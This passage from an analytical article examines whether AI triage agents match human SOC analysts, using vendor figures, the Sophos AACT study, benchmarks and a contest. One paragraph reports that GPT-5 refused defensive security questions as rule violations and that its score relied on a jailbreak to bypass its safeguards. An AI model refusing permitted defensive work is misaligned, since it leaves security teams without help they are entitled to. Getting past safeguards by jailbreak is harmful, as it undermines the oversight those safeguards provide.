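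CrowdStrike trained the product on millions of the same team's triage decisions, so the product may have learned the team's mistakes, and each shared mistake counts as a match. The company doesn't say whether it kept the test alerts separate from the training data.

The product may also have influenced the experts' decisions. In a later blog post, CrowdStrike says that Falcon Complete analysts use its AI agents extensively and continuously review and score the agents' decisions during real intrusions. If analysts saw the product's verdict before recording their own, some of the agreement could be deference, as in Microsoft's phishing trial. Measuring the 98% on decisions that analysts made without the product would avoid this problem, but CrowdStrike doesn't say whether it did so.

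### The case for CrowdStrike's figure

The figure has advantages over academic studies. It compares the product with experienced staff doing their normal job with their usual tools, when missing an attack could harm customers. By contrast, the three studies of repeated judgments in working SOCs tested only 20 people in total, under artificial conditions. A company of CrowdStrike's size can also compare far more alerts than any researcher. With 10,000 alerts, the 95% margin of error on a 98% agreement rate would be about 0.3 percentage points.

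Some customers also want a product that agrees with this team. A company that would otherwise pay Falcon Complete to triage its alerts presumably accepts the team's judgment, including how readily it escalates. If the product makes the same decisions 98% of the time, the company gets nearly the same service.

The figure is therefore reasonable evidence that the product can reproduce one expert team's routine decisions. CrowdStrike would need to publish more to show that the product is as good as the team.

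### Turning agreement into evidence of parity

The most useful addition would be a table comparing the product's verdicts with the experts', showing how many malicious alerts the product dismissed and how many harmless ones it escalated. CrowdStrike could also have a second expert judge a sample of the same alerts without seeing either verdict. If the two experts agree on 98% of alerts, the product disagrees with an expert as often as another expert does, but if they agree on 99.5%, it disagrees four times as often.

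Neither addition would show who is right when the product and an expert disagree. Independent reviewers could settle that with fairly little work, since they would need to judge only the disputed alerts. If there are only two possible verdicts, the product and the expert are both right or both wrong whenever they agree, so any difference in their accuracy must come from the alerts on which they disagree.

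Suppose the product and the experts judge 10,000 alerts and disagree on 200. Reviewers investigate those 200 without knowing which side gave which verdict.

| | Product wrong, expert right | Expert wrong, product right |
|---|---|---|
| Missed attacks | 70 | 20 |
| False alarms | 40 | 70 |
| Total | 110 | 90 |

The product made 20 more mistakes than the experts, a difference of 0.2 percentage points that could easily be chance. But it missed 50 more attacks, which is too large a difference to be explained by chance. Reviewing the alerts on which the product and the experts disagreed would take about 33 hours, at ten minutes per alert. This wouldn't reveal attacks that both missed, so the reviewers would also need to check some of the alerts on which the product and the experts agreed, or plant simulated attacks in the queue.

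### A system that learns analysts' habits

Sophos, a British security company that also monitors customers' systems, has published much more about a comparable system. In *Automated Alert Classification and Triage (AACT)*, Turcotte, Labrèche and Paquette (2025) describe a model that predicts whether an analyst would add an alert to an investigation. It isn't an agent, because it doesn't search for evidence. It relies mainly on how analysts treated alerts of the same type, or involving the same user or machine, over the previous day, week and month. If the predicted chance of an investigation is low enough, AACT closes the alert.

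In a test on 474,034 past alerts, of which analysts had investigated 34%, AACT predicted the analysts' decision correctly 87% of the time, with 79% precision and 78% recall. The researchers had removed another 728,834 alerts that AACT had already closed in live use. If those closures were all correct, including them would raise the score from 87% to about 95%, so the 87% doesn't show that AACT is worse than CrowdStrike's product.

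In live use, AACT closed 61% of about 3.1 million alerts over six months. Its false negative rate, the share of alerts worth investigating that it wrongly closed, was 1.36%. Turcotte and colleagues estimated this rate by sending analysts a sample of the alerts that AACT would otherwise have closed, drawn from every type of alert. They estimated that AACT wrongly closed less than one alert per customer per week. In all but two cases, the same security event set off other alerts that AACT handled correctly.

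The low miss rate doesn't make AACT equal to a tier-one analyst. AACT leaves 39% of alerts for people, including those it can't classify with confidence, whereas a tier-one analyst has to decide on these too. Turcotte and colleagues say experts found the miss rate acceptable partly because analysts make more mistakes as their workload grows. They don't report how often the analysts miss attacks, so it is unclear whether AACT or the analysts miss more.

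### Treating past decisions as truth

AACT's evaluation counts the analysts' decisions as correct, so AACT scores higher when it repeats their mistakes than when it avoids them. When an analyst wrongly labels an alert harmless, AACT also becomes more likely to close similar alerts, so fewer people see them and can notice the mistake. Both security events that AACT missed entirely followed wrong labels by analysts. Customers report most such mistakes, and Sophos corrects them before retraining the model, but a wrong label can affect live predictions in the meantime. Turcotte and colleagues suggest giving more weight to labels from experienced analysts and to labels on which several analysts agree.

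Reviewing a sample of the alerts AACT would have closed offers some protection, but how much depends on whether the reviewers see AACT's threat score. AACT normally displays this score, from 0 to 10, with the main reasons for it. A low score could encourage an analyst to close a sampled alert, which would make AACT's miss rate look lower than it is. Sophos could avoid this by hiding the score on sampled alerts, but Turcotte and colleagues don't say whether it does.

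A system can also match analysts without examining the evidence in an alert. The best predictor of whether analysts would investigate an alert was how often they had recently investigated that type of alert for the same customer. Turcotte and colleagues also tested AACT on a public set of simulated attacks with known correct labels. A rule based only on how often each type of alert had recently been malicious caught 88% of the attack alerts, while AACT caught 91%.

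An agent that only repeats analysts' usual verdict for each type of alert is most likely to fail when a real attack sets off an alert that is usually harmless, which is when a SOC most needs an analyst's judgment. Companies that report agreement with analysts should therefore give a separate figure for alerts on which the analysts departed from their usual verdict, because such an agent would do badly on those.

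### Benchmarks without analysts

Benchmarks built from known attacks can be scored without treating analysts' decisions as truth, but they often include no human scores. In *Before You Hand Over the Wheel*, Jajodia, Sultana and colleagues (2026) evaluated 11 language models on work they consider suitable for a junior analyst. In the main part of the evaluation, the models answered 229 questions about 25 incidents, taken from CyberDefenders, Blue Team Labs Online and TryHackMe, websites where people train for SOC work.

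Solutions to the exercises are available online, so the researchers rewrote the descriptions, removed names and renamed files to make memorized answers less useful. They also changed questions that gave too much away. For example, they asked whether there had been a port scan and, if so, from where, rather than which address had carried it out. The models could run commands and install security tools. The table shows results for five of the models.

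| Model | Average share of questions answered correctly | Incidents fully solved |
|---|---|---|
| Claude 4.5 Sonnet | 82% | 8 of 25 |
| GPT-5 | 81% | 5 of 25 |
| Claude 3.5 Sonnet | 71% | 4 of 25 |
| GPT-4o | 58% | 3 of 25 |
| Llama 3.1 8B | 7% | 0 of 25 |

Newer models have replaced Claude 4.5 Sonnet and GPT-5, which date from 2025, so these scores are a poor guide to what agents could do in late 2026. GPT-5's score also depended on a jailbreak, a prompt that bypasses a model's safeguards, because the model had treated the defensive questions as violating its rules. A SOC that used GPT-5 without a jailbreak might have got worse results.

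No analysts attempted the exercises. Fourteen security professionals and researchers answered a survey, but they rated only the rewording of some questions and the labels for the attackers' tactics. The "junior analyst" standard therefore comes from the source of the exercises rather than from anyone's measured performance.

The best model solved 8 of 25 incidents, but this result is hard to interpret without human scores. Each incident has about nine questions, so even a person who answered 82% of questions correctly, with mistakes spread at random, would fully solve only about four incidents. Junior analysts might do better or worse than the model on either questions answered correctly or incidents fully solved.

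### When five agent designs miss the same attacks

The October 2026 study *From Investigation Failures to Reliable SOC Agents* set a different task. Each agent received only an alert and had to search the logs for evidence, as an analyst would. All five agent designs caught 32 of the 225 attack alerts, as mentioned earlier, and all five missed another 26. For the other 167, the result depended on how the agent investigated.

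Agents often treated a search that found nothing as evidence that nothing had happened. One design dismissed 99% of attack alerts when its searches returned no records, compared with 30% when at least one search returned some. Having an agent review its own work reduced accuracy. One design's review stage corrected 25 wrong decisions but reversed 132 correct ones.

The researchers then built a sixth design, AIDA, in which one agent proposes a verdict, another challenges it, and a third decides. AIDA requires stronger evidence to close an alert than the other designs. It missed seven of the 225 attack alerts (3%) and caught 23 of the 26 that all the other designs had missed.

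All six designs used GPT-4.1, a model from April 2025, so the earlier misses did not reflect the model's limits. A low score for one agent is therefore weak evidence about AI agents in general. The 3% figure may be optimistic, because the researchers designed AIDA after studying the other agents' failures on the same alerts. On a second set of simulated attacks, AIDA caught 19 of 20 attack alerts.

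This study has no human comparison either, and analysts might have had good reason not to escalate many of the alerts that the agents missed. Of the 225 attack alerts, 220 came from an attacker looking for hidden web pages or for weaknesses in WordPress, a website publishing system. Under the benchmark's rules, all of these should be escalated. But the Eindhoven SOC escalates only attacks that at least partly succeed, so its analysts could properly close many of these alerts. A fair comparison would give analysts and agents the same escalation rule.

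It would also report the most serious alerts separately. Only two of the 225 alerts concerned an attacker gaining higher privileges on a machine, and AIDA missed one of them. Two alerts are too few to estimate its recall on such attacks, but its overall recall of 97% doesn't show that it detects them reliably.

Some benchmarks are too small to support any claim. *A Survey of Agentic AI and Cybersecurity* (2026) reports perfect precision and recall for a triage agent tested on six invented alerts. A rule-based system had a recall of 75%, so four of the six alerts must have been worth escalating. The rules caught three of them and the agent caught all four. An agent that catches half of all attacks would catch four out of four about 6% of the time.

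### A contest between human and AI-assisted teams

Hack The Box, a company that runs cybersecurity training and competitions, compared teams using AI agents with human-only teams in a 72-hour contest of 36 challenges. According to Help Net Security's *What happens when AI teams compete against human hackers*, 958 human-only teams and 120 AI teams attempted at least one challenge. The AI teams solved challenges at 3.2 times the rate of the human-only teams. Among the top 5%, the ratio fell to about 1.7, and the best human-only team solved more challenges than the best AI team.

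The overall comparison depends heavily on who entered. About 54% of the human-only teams solved nothing, compared with 27% of the AI teams, so the human average includes many teams that may have been beginners or given up early. The result for the top 5% is more informative about skilled people, but if it covers the top 5% of each group, it compares about 48 human-only teams with only six AI teams. People also oversaw the AI teams' agents, so the contest did not measure how agents perform alone.

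Hack The Box's *Stop hiring like it's 2025* nevertheless uses the results to advise companies on SOC staffing. It says that AI had its greatest advantage, nearly fourfold, on medium-difficulty challenges. It recommends introducing AI first among mid-career analysts because it says they spend much of their time on work of this difficulty. But the contestants were not SOC staff on shift, and the tasks mainly involved attacking systems. A contest challenge also has a solution to find, whereas most alerts are harmless. The contest therefore couldn't measure how often a team would raise a false alarm, or how well it would stay alert through hundreds of routine cases.

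Hack The Box also reports that the IT services company DXC has more than 1,200 AI agents doing tier-one work around the clock in its SOC, and has trained its former tier-one analysts for tier-two roles. This shows that a large company trusts agents with the work, but Hack The Box doesn't report how many attacks the agents miss or how the analysts performed before the agents took over. *Faster Isn't the Same as Right* (Vuksan, 2026) uses the breach of the phone-software company 3CX to argue that fast AI verdicts need stronger evidence behind them.

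### Why tier-two claims are harder to test

A tester can't score a tier-two investigation with a single verdict. Suppose an attacker has broken into eight machines. An analyst finds and disconnects seven of them. An agent finds and disconnects all eight, but also disconnects three healthy servers. The agent did better if the eighth machine would have let the attacker back in, and worse if the three servers ran a hospital's records system.

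Investigations also provide fewer test cases than alerts, and each takes longer. In the Sophos data, 1.2 million alerts led to 30,194 investigations, or about one for every 40 alerts. If an investigation takes three hours and triaging an alert takes ten minutes, an analyst would need 300 hours to complete 100 investigations, compared with about 17 hours to triage 100 alerts.

The steps of an investigation depend on one another. Jajodia and colleagues found that a model that failed to extract a malicious file from recorded network traffic couldn't answer later questions about the file. A model can therefore lose many points through one early mistake, and the tester has to decide whether to credit later steps that would have been right without it. Their benchmark also gives models the questions, whereas a tier-two analyst has to work out what to ask. The researchers say this kind of open-ended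 expert work is beyond the scope of their evaluation.

Recorded data can't reproduce everything a tier-two analyst does. During a live attack, an analyst may phone the owner of a server or lock an account, and the attacker may respond by switching to another account. A replayed attack continues the same way no matter what the analyst or agent does.

A tier-two baseline can also go out of date when tier one changes. If agents take over triage, they may escalate different alerts than people did, which would give tier-two analysts a different mix of cases. An agent that matched them on the old mix might not match them on the new one.

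Companies are already selling agents for this work. On its September 2026 product page, CrowdStrike says Charlotte AI coordinates investigations across computers, user accounts, cloud services and networks. It advertises 70% less manual effort during investigations and 90% shorter response times, both figures based on customers' own assessments. The only accuracy figure on the page is the 98% for triage, so buyers can't tell how often the investigations reach the right conclusion. The Cloud Security Alliance trial did score investigations, but it tested people working with an agent's help, not an agent alone.

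### Questions to ask of a parity claim

A vendor that builds a triage product on GPT-5 might advertise "tier-one performance" because the model judged 98% of alerts correctly. The figure could come from the second part of the evaluation by Jajodia and colleagues, in which GPT-5, one of four models tested, judged 132 of 135 network alerts correctly. The table applies the questions a buyer should ask about any such figure to this claim.

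| Question | Answer for GPT-5's 98% |
|---|---|
| Which analysts judged the same alerts, and how did they score? | None did |
| Who decided the correct verdicts? | The researchers, using the datasets' records of which traffic was malicious |
| Could the agent have learned the answers in advance? | Possibly, because both datasets are public |
| What was the base rate? | 50% in a set of 100 alerts and 14% in a set of 35 |
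| How many attacks did it miss, and how many false alarms did it raise? | It missed 3 of 55 attacks and raised no false alarms on 80 harmless alerts |
| Did it have to find the evidence? | Only within a short recording of network traffic supplied with each alert |
| How much of the job did the test cover? | Verdicts on network alerts, with no phishing or stolen accounts |
| Is the tested version the one on sale? | The vendor would have to say, because its product may use different instructions and tools |

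The answers support the narrower claim that the model was good at distinguishing attack traffic from harmless traffic in recordings like these. With 55 attacks, the 95% confidence interval for its recall is about 85% to 98%. The larger set was also easier than a live network in one respect, because its creators recorded harmless and malicious traffic separately.

The 98% score is more impressive on the larger set than on the smaller one, where closing every alert would have scored 86%. Another model, DeepSeek-Reasoner, also scored 86% on the smaller set, although it caught four of the five attacks.

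The vendor could add the missing human baseline at modest cost. At ten minutes per alert, a tier-one analyst could judge all 135 in about 23 hours. If the vendor recruited five analysts from different SOCs and gave them the same recordings and instructions as the product, it could compare their missed attacks and false alarms with the product's.
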